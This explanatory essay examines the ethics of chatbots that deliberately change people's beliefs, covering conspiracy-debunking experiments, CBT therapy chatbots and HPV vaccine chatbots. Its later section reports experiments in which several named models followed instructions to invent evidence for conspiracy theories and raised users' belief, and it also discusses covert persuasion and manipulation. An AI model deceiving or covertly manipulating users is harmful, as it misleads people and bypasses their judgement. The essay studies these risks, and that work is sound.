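# Consent and legitimacy when AI deliberately changes people's beliefs for good ends

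## What does it mean for an AI to change beliefs deliberately and for good ends?

An artificial intelligence (AI) system changes beliefs deliberately when somebody has instructed or designed it to move a person's beliefs or emotions in a chosen direction. Most of these systems are chatbots, which converse in ordinary language and can respond to the specific reasons a person gives. Companies use them to sell things. Researchers, clinicians and health agencies also use them for ends that most people would call good, such as correcting false beliefs, easing depression and raising vaccination rates. The ethical debate is about when such an end justifies trying to change somebody's mind, and what that person should know or agree to beforehand.

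### Three cases

In the conspiracy case, a chatbot argues a user out of a conspiracy theory. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) asked American adults online to describe a conspiracy theory they found credible, explain why, and rate their confidence in it from 0 to 100. In the standard version, believers then had three rounds of conversation with a language model, a format the same researchers had introduced in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024). Hidden instructions gave the model the person's rating and reasons, along with the goal to "very effectively persuade users to stop believing in the conspiracy theory". The text shown to participants described the AI as "neutral and non-judgmental" and gave the purpose as seeing how humans and AI can engage around complicated topics.

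In the therapy case, a chatbot disputes a depressed user's belief that they are worthless. It uses cognitive restructuring, a method from cognitive behavioural therapy. *Crisp* (2025), a project to build cognitive restructuring dialogues, describes the method as turning negative thoughts into "more helpful and positive ones". In *Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health Intervention* (2025), Campellone, Flom and colleagues tested a version of the app Woebot with a tool called the Thought Challenger. The user picks out a negative thought and the distortion in it, and the program helps them form a more adaptive thought. Therabot, a Dartmouth College chatbot, draws on similar methods in freer conversation. Its users' depressive symptoms fell over a four-week trial, according to Dartmouth's *Nicholas Jacobson Recognized for Foundational Therabot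 Trial* (2026).

The vaccine case is a health service's chatbot that encourages a doubtful parent to have a child vaccinated. *A vaccine chatbot intervention for parents to improve HPV vaccination uptake* (Hou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial with parents of middle-school girls. HPV, the human papillomavirus, can cause several cancers. Another trial, *Large Language Model Chatbot Conversations vs Public Health Materials* (2025), compared chatbot conversations with ordinary reading material and includes some of the chatbot's replies. In these, the chatbot acknowledges that other parents worry, lists mild side effects such as headache and low fever, and calls vaccination "a powerful step" in protecting the child from certain cancers.

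### What makes the influence deliberate

Influence is deliberate when it has a purpose, which can come from the model's instructions, its training or the product built around it. In the conspiracy case, the purpose comes from the instruction to the model. It can also come from training. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which models became more persuasive after being trained on feedback about whether they had convinced the user. The Thought Challenger is an example of a product with such a purpose, since it exists to change thoughts whatever any single prompt contains.

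Much of the influence that chatbots have on people is not deliberate. Bengio and colleagues describe how products that developers have tuned for engagement can foster dependence and reinforce harmful beliefs without anyone intending it. Klenk (2025), in *The Ethics of Generative AI*, asks how to evaluate people being misled when there is no "identifiable human intention" to account for it. These may well be the larger problems in practice, but they differ in kind from deliberate persuasion because nobody has an aim to disclose or ask the user to accept.

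The wording of a prompt does not always show whether an AI is being used to change beliefs deliberately. Costello and colleagues also ran a version of their experiment in which the instructions never mentioned persuasion. The model was told to provide accurate information about the conspiracy theory and explain why the claims for it were true or false, and belief fell about as much as before. The prompt alone describes informing, but the researchers had selected people who held the belief and measured how far it dropped, so the purpose of changing beliefs was in the experiment's design. An ordinary assistant that gives the same facts to someone who asks about the moon landing has no such purpose behind it. Training a general assistant to push back on conspiracy theories whenever they come up falls in between, because the developer has chosen which way to move beliefs, though not for any user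 in particular.

For this reason, it helps to focus on the deployer rather than the software. The deployer is the person or organization that sets the AI's persuasive aim and makes the AI available to users. It is also the one who can ask for consent.

### The basic terms

Rational persuasion means trying to change a belief by offering reasons and evidence that the person can assess. One participant in the 2024 conspiracy experiment believed that burning jet fuel could not have melted the steel of the World Trade Center. The model replied with a reason the participant could check: steel loses about half its strength at 650 degrees Celsius, so it can give way without melting.

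The words "can assess" raise one complication. El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, point out that arguments in technical language the listener cannot follow are manipulation that only looks like rational persuasion. The standard conspiracy dialogue used simple language, but it contained on average about 26 separate factual claims, and few people could check that many during a short chat. Hidden aims raise another complication. For El-Sayed and colleagues, persuasion is rational if the system gives relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Two years later, an overlapping group at Google DeepMind, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), wrote in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* that rational persuasion "relies on transparent goals". The standard conspiracy dialogue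 passes the 2024 test but arguably fails the 2026 one. "Covert persuasion" is a useful name for persuasion whose aim is hidden from the person, however good the arguments are.

Manipulation is usually defined as influence that works by misleading a person or bypassing their judgement. A vaccine chatbot would manipulate a hesitant parent by telling them that the other families at school will think them careless. Philosophers disagree about what counts as manipulation, and an appeal to feeling does not always qualify. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) gives the example of graphic pictures of the dangers of smoking, which may tell the viewer nothing new but do not seem obviously manipulative. Bengio and colleagues describe manipulation as influencing someone to achieve a goal without their full awareness or understanding. The standard conspiracy dialogue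 could count as manipulation under that description, although they present it as potentially beneficial persuasion. An influence can be manipulative and still do good, and the difficult cases are those where both may be true.

Deception means deliberately causing a false belief, and most of these authors treat it as a special case of manipulation. A therapeutic chatbot would deceive users if it claimed to have once been depressed. Woebot's makers, by contrast, say explicitly that it is not a human or a therapist. The note about a "neutral" AI in the conspiracy experiment is harder to classify. It may have been meant to describe the tone of the conversation, but a participant could easily have taken it to mean that the AI had no stake in the outcome.

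Nudging changes how a choice is presented, without removing options and often without giving reasons. The vaccine chatbot would be nudging if it ended by offering a ready-made appointment that the parent could decline with one tap. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a surgeon who cites a 90% survival rate instead of a 10% fatality rate, and leaves open which nudges are manipulative.

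Paternalism is interfering with a person for their own good without regard to their will. The chatbot would be acting paternalistically if the depressed user asked it to listen and not argue, but it kept disputing the thought because its designers judged that this works better. Epistemic paternalism is a variety that concerns only knowledge. It means interfering with a person's inquiry, without consulting them, so that they end up with more accurate beliefs. A company would be practising it if it added the conspiracy chatbot to a general search tool without telling users.

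Legitimacy is a deployer's standing to pursue a persuasive aim, which is separate from whether the aim is good. Imagine a public health service and a vaccine manufacturer run the same vaccine chatbot with the same script. Both versions give parents the same facts and children the same protection. Many people would still object to the manufacturer's version, and their objection cannot be to the aim or the arguments, because the health service's version shares both.

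### Good for whom?

"Good end" can mean at least three things. An end can be good for the user in the user's own judgment, good for the user in someone else's judgment, or good for other people.

In the therapy case, the AI's goal comes closest to the user's own. Someone who opens a self-help app because of low mood presumably wants to feel better, but that doesn't mean they agree that a particular thought is mistaken. *Evaluating an LLM-Powered Chatbot for Cognitive Restructuring* (2025), a study with mental health professionals, lists a scenario in which the therapist regards a thought as distorted and the user does not. It also records a session in which the chatbot treated normal anger as a distortion. In such cases the end is good in the designer's judgement, and the user's general wish to recover may not be enough to justify changing the belief. Depression makes this harder because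 it can affect the judgement with which a person rejects help. That gives a therapist some reason not to accept "no, I really am worthless" as final, but it doesn't give a chatbot a reliable way to tell a symptom from a fair complaint.

In the conspiracy case, the change in belief is good mainly by someone else's judgement rather than the believer's. In the first of the 2026 experiments, participants began with an average confidence of about 82 out of 100, and they had not come to have their minds changed. A defender can reply that nearly everyone wants true beliefs, so a correction serves a wish the believer already has. This reply has some force, but the believer thinks the wish is already satisfied, and the deployer is the one who disagrees. The deployer can also be wrong, since some conspiracies are real, as Costello and colleagues note. They give a further reason for intervening, which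 is that conspiracy theories can damage public health and democratic legitimacy and feed extremism. Preventing these harms benefits others, so a deployer who relies on this reason is no longer acting only for the user's sake.

In the vaccine case, the AI changes the parent's mind mainly for the child's direct benefit, though vaccination can also protect people outside the family by reducing the spread of infection. But the parent almost certainly wants a healthy child, so they may share the AI's aim and disagree only about whether the vaccine is safe and necessary.

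Which of these a deployer has in mind affects what a refusal means. When a person refuses something meant for their own benefit, others should usually accept the refusal. A parent who refuses the conversation is deciding partly on behalf of somebody else. This may justify a health service in trying harder, but it does not by itself justify every method of doing so.

### Harm from the process and harm from the result

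Persuasion can cause what El-Sayed and colleagues call process harm and outcome harm. Process harm comes from manipulative elements of the persuasion, which damage a person's autonomy or the integrity of their thinking. Outcome harm comes from what the person then believes or does. El-Sayed and colleagues hold that rational persuasion causes no process harm but can still cause outcome harm. For example, an AI might use sound arguments to talk someone into a healthier diet, and the person might then develop an eating disorder.

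In the vaccine case, a chatbot could answer every question honestly and the child could still have a rare allergic reaction, which would be outcome harm alone. If a chatbot lied about side effects and the parent agreed, the process would be harmful even if the child was vaccinated safely. This can also happen on a smaller scale in therapy. The professionals who reviewed the cognitive restructuring chatbot warned that ending a suggestion with "right?" could pressure an anxious user to agree, even if the suggestion is sensible.

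Akbulut and colleagues hold that manipulation always involves process harm, whether or not it succeeds, and that this makes it *pro tanto* wrong, meaning that it always counts against an action but can be outweighed. They also tried to measure process harm and outcome harm separately, in nine studies with 10,101 participants in the United States, Britain and India. Some participants talked with a model that had a covert goal and was told to use manipulative techniques. Others talked with a model that had the covert goal but was instead told not to deceive. The researchers used the number of manipulative cues as a stand-in for process harm, and changes in belief and behaviour as a stand-in for outcome harm. The frequency of the cues did not consistently predict how much people's beliefs and behaviour changed. The measure of outcome harm is rough, since it counts any change of mind, including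 a reasonable one. Even so, the finding is a reason not to judge whether a method is manipulative by the size of its effect.

Three families of views give these considerations different weight. Autonomy-based views focus on whether the influence respects the person's capacity to weigh reasons and decide for themselves. On these views, bypassing that capacity is wrong even when the result is good, although some allow that a good result can outweigh the wrong.

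On outcome-based views, the merit of an intervention depends on whether people end up better off than they would have without it, with truer beliefs, less suffering or less disease. Consent and honesty then matter to the extent that they improve the results, for example by preserving trust in doctors or AI systems.

Under procedural views, legitimacy depends on who chose the aim, by what authority, and whether the people affected can challenge the choice. On these views, a deployer with a sound aim and honest arguments can still lack legitimacy if nobody gave it the authority to decide which beliefs need changing.

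## How well do chatbots correct conspiracy beliefs and vaccine doubts?

Chatbots can lower people's belief in conspiracy theories. In controlled experiments, people who discussed their theory with a chatbot lost about 7 to 17 points more confidence in it, on a 100-point scale, than people who did not. The evidence on vaccination is more mixed. In a trial in China, parents with access to a chatbot were more likely to have a daughter vaccinated or book an appointment. In another trial, a chatbot did no better than written materials.

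These results matter for the ethics of persuasion because a deployer who justifies using an AI to persuade people by its benefits has to show that those benefits are real and that openly giving people the same information would not do as much good.

### The 2024 experiment

In their 2024 experiment, Costello and colleagues first asked participants to describe a conspiracy theory and the evidence for it. GPT-4 Turbo, then one of OpenAI's leading models, summarized each person's answers in one sentence. Participants rated their confidence in that sentence from 0 to 100, and the researchers kept only those who rated it 50 or above.

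The researchers then randomly assigned about 60% of the participants to discuss their theory with GPT-4 Turbo. The others talked with the same model about the American medical system, firefighters, or whether cats are better than dogs. This control group was necessary because people who give an extreme rating often give a milder one the next time, whatever happens in between.

In the debunking group, the model replied to each person's own evidence over three rounds, often writing several hundred words per reply. The average conversation took 8.4 minutes. Everyone then rated the same sentence again, and the researchers contacted participants in the first of their two studies after 10 days and after two months.

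In the first study, belief fell by 21.4% of its starting level in the debunking group and by 1.0% in the control group. The gap between the groups, adjusted for starting beliefs, was 16.8 points. In the second study, belief fell by 19.4% and 2.9% respectively, and the gap was 12.3 points.

The fall of about 20% is a drop in average confidence and does not mean that one believer in five gave up the theory. In the first study, 27.4% of the debunking group ended below the midpoint of the scale, compared with 2.4% of the control group. Most participants therefore still thought their theory more likely true than false, although many were less sure of it.

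The change lasted at least two months, with ratings at 10 days and at two months about the same as those straight after the conversation. Roughly a third of participants had dropped out by the two-month survey, but their initial beliefs were similar to those of the participants who stayed. Belief in conspiracy theories the chatbot had not discussed also fell, by about 3 points on average, and most of that drop remained at two months.

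The effect was smaller for people who called the theory extremely important to their view of the world, but their beliefs still shifted by about 6 points. The effect was larger for people who trusted AI or public institutions.

There is much less evidence about behavior. Participants said they would be more willing to unfollow accounts that promote the theory and to ignore or argue with people who believe it. They were not significantly less willing to join a protest supporting it, though few had wanted to in the first place.

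The researchers also tried to measure something closer to action by having GPT-4 Turbo write a petition against each person's theory and asking the person to sign it. But for one participant who thought the government was hiding aliens, the model wrote a petition for more government transparency about aliens. Other people who rated the petitions judged that only about half opposed the theory at all, so the researchers dropped the measure.

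A professional fact-checker examined 128 claims the model made in representative conversations and rated 127 of them true and one misleading.

A related worry is that the chatbot would talk people out of believing in conspiracies that really happened. About 1.2% of participants in the second study had named one, such as MK Ultra, the CIA's secret experiments in mind control. Their belief did not fall, which differed significantly from the result for other theories. But this is weak evidence that the method leaves true beliefs intact, because so few people were involved that the estimate's margin runs from a fall of 39 points to a rise of 52.

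Costello and colleagues told participants that they were talking to an AI in order to avoid deception, even though earlier research suggested that people resist corrections labeled as coming from AI. The researchers also described the AI as neutral and did not reveal that it had been instructed to persuade. The consent screen explained that taking part was voluntary and described how the researchers would share the data. Afterwards, the researchers told participants about the limitations of generative AI. Participants had agreed to join a study and talk with an AI, but the researchers had not asked them whether they would accept an attempt to change their minds.

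### The expression of concern

In 2026, the journal *Science*, which had published the experiment, issued an expression of concern, a notice that warns readers about possible problems while editors look into them. Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* describes two errors. The published analysis did not screen out participants the way the article said it did, and a mistake in merging code added extra rows to the public dataset. As a result, outsiders had trouble reproducing some of the exact values.

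The accepted manuscript's abstract lists 2,190 conspiracy believers, but the sample sizes it gives for the two studies, 774 and 1,553, add up to 2,327.

Costello and colleagues told *Science* that their results kept the same direction, statistical significance and substantive size in a corrected analysis. In September 2026 they added corrected files to the experiment's public data archive, *Data from* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024). The corrected samples are 748 people in the first study and 1,346 in the second. Across both studies, 2,044 of these people rated their belief before and after the conversation.

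The revised abstract in the archive keeps all the main findings. Belief falls by about 20%, the drop lasts two months, and it occurs among people with deeply entrenched beliefs. As of early December 2026, *Science* does not appear to have published the correction.

The errors affect which participants the researchers counted, and they look like record-keeping mistakes. Removing about 150 people from a sample of nearly 2,200 is unlikely to erase a gap of 12 to 17 points. But the reassurance so far comes from the researchers who made the mistakes, so it is useful to know whether anyone else gets the same result.

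### Replications and harder cases

At least one outside group has reproduced the results. In Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, the political scientist Brendan Nyhan reports that he did so with students in two independent experiments at Dartmouth College. Many of the other follow-up experiments involve members of the original team. These are good evidence that the effect extends to new topics and newer models, but weaker evidence that it doesn't depend on how this team runs its studies.

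One of these follow-ups tested chatbots on a theory close to many people's political identity. Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues on Democracy*, recruited 1,802 Republicans who believed that fraud had affected the 2020 presidential election. Some talked with a chatbot that tailored its facts to their claim, and others with one that tailored its arguments to their values. Both versions reduced confidence in the claim by about the same amount, compared with an unrelated conversation and with a plain statement that the claim was incorrect. Confidence fell most among people who began with the strongest beliefs. Debunking conversations have also reduced belief in antisemitic conspiracy theories and improved attitudes towards Jews among people who started with unfavorable ones.

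Old conspiracy theories are in one way easy to correct, because investigators have spent decades collecting evidence against them. Much less evidence exists in the first days after a shocking event.

*Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments, one run 3 to 11 days after a gunman tried to kill Donald Trump in July 2024 and the other 6 to 8 days after the assassination of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. The 472 participants in the first and 1,042 in the second all held conspiratorial views about the event. Some talked with a chatbot meant to change those views, some read a fixed list of the known facts, and some discussed an unrelated topic with a chatbot.

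In both experiments, the debunking conversation lowered belief by about 7 points more than the unrelated conversation did, roughly half the effect in the 2024 studies. The debunking conversation also lowered belief more than the list of facts did, by 5.6 points in the Trump experiment and 6.5 in the Kirk experiment. The list is a more demanding comparison than the unrelated conversation because people who read it also received information about the event.

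The conversation did not increase trust in the official explanation of the Trump shooting, perhaps because there was hardly any official explanation to trust. In the Kirk experiment, trust rose compared with the unrelated conversation, but not significantly compared with the list.

The debunking conversations had inconsistent effects on how people judged later events. Two months after the first Trump shooting, a second gunman hid on Trump's property and was later charged with attempted assassination. People who had the debunking conversation were less likely to think the truth about this second incident would stay hidden. The Kirk participants later answered questions about an attack on a Michigan church, and their earlier conversations made no significant difference to their beliefs about it.

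The ethics of correcting a conspiracy theory also depend on how new the theory is. In the Trump conversations, the model relied less on evidence than it did with classic theories and more on urging caution, asking questions and recommending credible sources. It is fair to tell someone that the facts are not yet known, but then the deployer doesn't know what happened either. A deployer who tries to lower belief in a cover-up three days after an event therefore runs a greater risk of being wrong than one who argues that the moon landing was real.

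These results are safer to compare in points than in standard deviations, the unit researchers often use to put different studies on one scale. A standard deviation measures how much people's answers vary, so the same change in points equals more standard deviations when the answers are close together. In the Trump experiment, a 7-point drop came to 0.38 standard deviations on one question about the conspiracy and 0.27 on another. Experiments that recruit only believers also narrow the range of starting answers, which helps explain why some reported effects look very large. The 16.8-point gap in the first 2024 study came to 1.15 standard deviations.

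### Which part of the conversation changes minds?

A chatbot might persuade people with facts, but also by being patient and polite, answering objections, or seeming impartial. In the two experiments in *Just the Facts*, which had 2,193 participants in total, Costello and colleagues removed or changed these features one at a time.

Most of the changes to the method made no substantial difference. Belief fell about as much when the model gave answers half as long, when the researchers presented the exchange as a debate, or when they told participants beforehand that the AI would try to change their minds. A single message written for the individual worked about as well as a conversation. In another experiment, the method still worked when people thought they were talking to a human (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025, *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs*).

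The effect did shrink substantially when the model had to persuade people without evidence or reasoning, even though it could still say that the theory was false. Participants' explanations fit this result, since people whose belief fell a lot tended to mention facts and arguments and were less likely to mention feeling understood.

The finding supports defenders of these chatbots, because it suggests that the method works mainly by giving people reasons and doesn't need flattery or pretended neutrality. If so, a deployer could be open about its aim without making the chatbot much less effective.

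But the first of the two experiments, which tested every change except the single message, could not rule out moderate losses. Each altered version had between 127 and 164 participants, and the researchers had planned the numbers so that they would probably detect a change that halved the effect. They could easily have missed one that reduced it by a fifth. The participants were also paid to take a survey, so telling them about the aim could not put many of them off having the conversation, though it might put off people who come across a chatbot on their own.

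The researchers also tested whether the effect came from the way they measured belief. In the usual procedure, people write about their evidence before they rate their belief, and the writing may itself shake or strengthen that belief. The statement they rate may also include details they cited, so a lower rating could mean that they doubt a detail rather than the theory. The researchers tried asking for the rating earlier and leaving the person's evidence out of the statement. Belief fell about as much with either change.

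A chatbot can also weaken a belief without arguing against it. Researchers have tested a "street epistemologist" chatbot, which encourages believers to reflect on the uncertainties in their theory. Conviction weakened among people who talked with it, but also among people who reflected on their beliefs without a chatbot, so the chatbot may not have caused much of the change.

Reflection may explain part of the other results too, but probably not all of them. In the 2024 studies, control participants also wrote about their theory and the evidence for it, and their belief then fell by no more than 3%. The chatbot was also much less effective when it could not use evidence. Still, explaining why you believe something is different from looking for reasons to doubt it, which a chatbot's counterevidence prompts people to do. Some of the effect that researchers credit to the AI's facts may therefore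 come from people reconsidering their beliefs.

If reflection achieves even part of the result, deployers have a gentler option. The person supplies the doubts and decides how much they matter, without having to trust a machine's account of the facts. If a deployer chose the exercise to weaken a particular belief, it would still be deliberate belief change.

### Chatbots can also make people believe conspiracy theories

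If people change their minds because a chatbot gives them facts, it matters whether they can tell when a claim is false. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, ran four experiments on this with 3,996 American adults. Participants chose a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and the researchers kept only participants whose starting confidence in it was between 25 and 75. They then randomly assigned each person to a chatbot that argued either for or against the theory.

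The instructions allowed the model to invent evidence in three of the experiments and required it to use only accurate and truthful arguments in the other. The table shows the average change in belief, in points.

| Model and instructions | Arguing for the theory | Arguing against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to be accurate | +4.6 | −11.0 |
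| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

When the models were allowed to lie, most of them could raise belief in a conspiracy theory about as much as they could lower it. OpenAI's safeguards on the standard GPT-4o made almost no difference, since the model followed the instruction to promote the theory 97% of the time. One participant began a conversation 49% confident that the government sprays chemicals from planes to control people's behavior, and was 99% confident after GPT-4o supplied made-up evidence for it.

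Participants did not seem to notice that anything was wrong. In the first experiment, they rated the chatbot that promoted conspiracy theories as more informative and more collaborative than the one that argued against them, and its arguments as stronger. They rated the two as about equally unbiased. Their trust in AI rose after both kinds of conversation, and more after the misleading kind.

This changes how to read the 2024 experiment. People may well respond to good evidence, as Costello and colleagues inferred from the result, but they also respond to bad evidence that looks good, because they cannot check a dozen claims in the middle of a conversation. That a chatbot persuaded someone is therefore poor evidence that the person assessed its arguments. Much depends on whether the claims are accurate, which the deployer controls far more than the user does.

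Debunking had a stronger effect than promoting the theory on some measures. In the first experiment, 16% of people in the debunking group changed their belief by 40 points or more, compared with 7% of those who heard arguments for the theory. In the fourth experiment, participants wrote a social media post about the theory and said how likely they would be to share it. Conversations against the theory greatly reduced the percentage of people who said they would post something in favor of it. Conversations promoting the theory raised that percentage only slightly or not at all, even though they changed private belief about as much. People may be more careful about what they say in public than about what they come to believe. However, the posts were only an exercise and were never published.

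Telling GPT-4o to be accurate cut the effect of its arguments for conspiracy theories by about two-thirds and left the effect of its arguments against them roughly the same. The model failed to promote the theory in about 15% of the conversations where it was supposed to. Researchers who read a sample of these found that it had often started presenting facts and ended up arguing against the theory. The instruction to be accurate also weakened its case when it did promote the theory.

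Belief in the theories still rose a little, because a chatbot can mislead people with selectively chosen true statements, which researchers call paltering. For example, a chatbot could describe several real government cover-ups and let the user infer that the theory must also be true. Checking each claim separately would not catch this, because each one is true.

Even with the accuracy instruction, an automated fact-checker rated 4% of the debunking chatbot's relevant claims as false. A typical conversation contained about 12 checkable claims, so this is roughly one false claim in every two conversations. The error rate was higher than in the 2024 experiment, where 127 of 128 claims were true, although the model was different and the checker was software. A deployer that tells users its chatbot will rely on facts should expect some of the chatbot's claims to be false.

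The fourth experiment suggests that developers can build more resistance into a model. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had the same permission to invent evidence as the other models, but it refused or argued against the theory in most of the conversations where it was told to promote it. Belief fell by 14 points on average among the people it was supposed to persuade. Claude, Gemini and Grok followed the instruction in most conversations. Users usually can't know which instructions one of these systems has received or how it would respond to bad ones.

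Corrections worked well. After each misleading conversation, the researchers told participants that the AI might have used false information, and a new copy of GPT-4o rebutted the false claims. In the first experiment, this lowered belief to about 6 points below its starting level. However, everyone in the misleading group received a correction within minutes. People misled by a chatbot in ordinary life might hear a correction months later or never.

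In the four experiments combined, people who trusted AI more were easier to persuade in both directions. The debunking effect in 2024 was also larger among people who trusted AI more. A deployer that persuades people for good ends therefore relies partly on trust that also makes them easier to persuade for bad ends, and its success may increase that trust. People who used AI frequently were harder to persuade.

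### Vaccine doubts

Conspiracy experiments usually measure what people say they believe, but vaccination trials can apply a harder test by measuring whether people act on their beliefs. Two trials of chatbots about HPV vaccination reached different conclusions.

Hou and colleagues ran a trial in China with 2,671 parents of middle-school girls. Over two weeks, 7.1% of the parents with access to the chatbot had their daughter vaccinated or booked an appointment, compared with 1.8% of the parents without it. That is about one extra girl vaccinated or booked for every 19 parents with access. The relative increase is large, but about 93% of parents in the chatbot group had done neither.

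The other trial, *Large Language Model Chatbot Conversations vs Public Health Materials* (*JAMA Network Open*), included 1,297 parents. The chatbot had no advantage over written materials and did not increase vaccination.

The results probably differ partly because the trials made different comparisons. The Chinese trial compared parents who had a chatbot with parents who did not. A chatbot could do better in that comparison just by giving parents information they would not otherwise have looked for, or by reminding them that the vaccine exists. A good leaflet might have done the same. The second trial compared the chatbot with good written information, so it tested whether the conversation itself adds anything, which the Chinese trial could not show. The second trial's result does not show that a chatbot is useless to parents who would otherwise get nothing.

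The amount of contact differed too. The Chinese parents could return to the chatbot over two weeks, which gave them time to think of new questions, talk to family or a doctor, and schedule the appointment. The parents in the second trial had one short conversation. That may be enough to change an opinion, but a parent whose worries have eased may still never get round to arranging the vaccination.

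The way the Chinese trial measured success may also have made the chatbot look more effective than it was. The 7.1% figure includes appointments, and families do not keep every appointment. After only two weeks, some of the difference might also come from parents who acted sooner than they otherwise would have, in which case the gap between the groups would shrink over the following year. The second trial, by contrast, could have missed a rise of one or two percentage points, because it had only about 1,300 people and few parents vaccinate a child in any given few weeks.

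Written materials matched a chatbot on vaccines, but a chatbot beat a list of facts after the Trump and Kirk shootings, possibly because doubts about the HPV vaccine are fairly predictable. Many parents worry about side effects or wonder whether their child is too young, and health agencies have had years to write good answers. Conspiracy believers cite all sorts of evidence, so a general list of facts will often miss the piece that convinced a particular person. This would also explain why a single tailored message worked about as well as a conversation in *Just the Facts*. If this explanation is right, a chatbot is most useful when nobody can predict a person's reasons.

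A parent can see plainly what a vaccine leaflet recommends, and can put it down, reread it or show it to a doctor. If leaflets work as well as chatbots, a health service has little reason to use a more personal form of persuasion, and even less reason to hide its aim. To compare the two, researchers could give one group of parents a chatbot and another group a good leaflet for the same period, then check vaccination records a year later.

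## What do therapeutic chatbots change, and what has the user asked for?

People who open a therapeutic chatbot usually want to feel better, and trials suggest that these chatbots reduce symptoms of depression a little, at least for a few weeks. Many of the chatbots work partly by changing what users believe about themselves and the people around them. Users have normally agreed to the goal and the general method, but seldom to each change of belief. Some of these beliefs are about subjects, such as their religion or their marriage, on which they never asked for the chatbot's opinion.

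### How therapy changes a belief

Cognitive behavioral therapy (CBT), the approach chatbots use most often, starts from the idea that people's interpretations of events affect how they feel and what they do. *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression* (Yuan, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes the core of CBT as identifying and correcting a person's cognitive biases and adjusting unhelpful behavior. Correcting a bias means changing a belief, which is supposed to improve the person's mood.

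Suppose a woman forgets her sister's birthday and types "I always fail people" into a CBT chatbot. The chatbot first helps her name the thought by asking what happened, what she felt, and what went through her mind. She did forget the birthday and did feel ashamed, but "I always fail people" is her interpretation, and it could be wrong.

Sekizawa and colleagues (2026), in *Effect of AI-Based Natural Language Feedback on Engagement and Clinical Outcomes*, tested software that gave feedback on a seven-column worksheet in an online program for Japanese adults. If someone entered a feeling where the thought belonged, the software suggested a revision.

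Next, the chatbot asks for evidence for and against the thought. In support of it, the woman remembers the birthday and a dinner she canceled in March. Against it, she remembers driving her sister to the hospital and helping a colleague through a bad year. The model supplied most of the facts in the conspiracy experiments, but here they come from the user's life, and the chatbot cannot check them. It mainly asks questions, although its choice of questions can suggest which answers matter.

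The chatbot then helps her form an alternative, such as "I forgot something that mattered to my sister, but people can usually rely on me." She rates her shame again to see whether it has eased.

Finally, she tests the new thought. She might predict that her sister will be cold if she calls to apologize, then call and compare the prediction with what happens. Software can help because it is available when she does the exercise. In VTDigger's *Can a chatbot be a responsible therapist?* (2026), Michael Heinz, the psychiatrist who led the trial of Therabot, imagines a chatbot guiding patients between therapy sessions through exposure exercises, in which they face something they fear. But chatbots have rarely used exposure so far, and only one of the ten trials that Yuan and colleagues reviewed included it.

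These steps can change several beliefs at once. The woman would probably concede that "always" is an exaggeration. But whether forgetting a birthday counts as failing someone depends on what she thinks sisters owe each other. If the chatbot replies that everyone forgets birthdays, it offers her a looser standard, and no evidence from her life can show that standard is correct.

The exercise can also confirm the original thought, or much of it. The user may look at the evidence and conclude that she has let several people down this year. An apology would then help more than a kinder description of herself. If the program treats the exercise as complete only when the thought becomes milder, the outcome is set before she weighs the evidence.

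### What the trials found

*Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau, 2025) reports the best-known trial of a therapeutic chatbot that uses generative AI to write its own replies. The researchers recruited 210 adults with depression, generalized anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. They gave 106 of them the chatbot, Therabot, immediately and put the other 104 on a waitlist. The app prompted its users every day for four weeks, and they averaged about six hours of total use.

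*Therapeutic Chatbot Shows Promise in Randomized Clinical Trial* (Psychiatric News, 2025) reports that PHQ-9 depression scores, which range from 0 to 27, fell by 6.13 points among people who had Therabot, compared with 2.63 among those still waiting for it. Symptoms of anxiety and disordered eating also improved more with Therabot.

The 3.5-point difference is the best estimate of what access to Therabot added. Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* reports a 51% average reduction in symptoms among people with depression, but this compares users with their own starting scores, so it includes any improvement that would have happened without the chatbot.

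Staff also monitored users' conversations with Therabot. They stepped in 15 times over safety concerns, such as suicidal thoughts, and corrected 13 inappropriate replies, some of which gave medical advice. The trial therefore provides little evidence about how safe the chatbot would be if nobody were reading the conversations.

A smaller trial suggests that a chatbot may not need a therapeutic design to help. In *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 147 adults who were not receiving psychiatric treatment to a therapy chatbot, ChatGPT or no treatment for three weeks. The therapy chatbot used solution-focused therapy, which helps people find a small step toward solving a problem and puts less emphasis on disputing their thoughts. The researchers told the ChatGPT group to talk to it about whatever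 was bothering them.

Depression scores on the PHQ-9 fell 2.7 points more with the therapy chatbot, and 2.5 points more with ChatGPT, than with no treatment. Both differences are smaller than the roughly 3.3 points that clinicians commonly treat as the smallest important change. Neither chatbot significantly improved anxiety, well-being or scores on a second depression scale, and there was no significant difference between the two chatbots.

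This does not prove that the two work equally well. The trial was too small to rule out a moderate difference between the chatbots. Many participants also dropped out, and only 39% of the therapy group completed all nine sessions. Still, the result raises the possibility that people can feel somewhat better without a program built to correct their thinking. Yuan and colleagues also cite evidence from human therapy that behavioral activation, which gets people doing worthwhile activities again, may relieve depression about as well as full CBT. A user who doesn't want a chatbot to dispute her beliefs may therefore have a good alternative.

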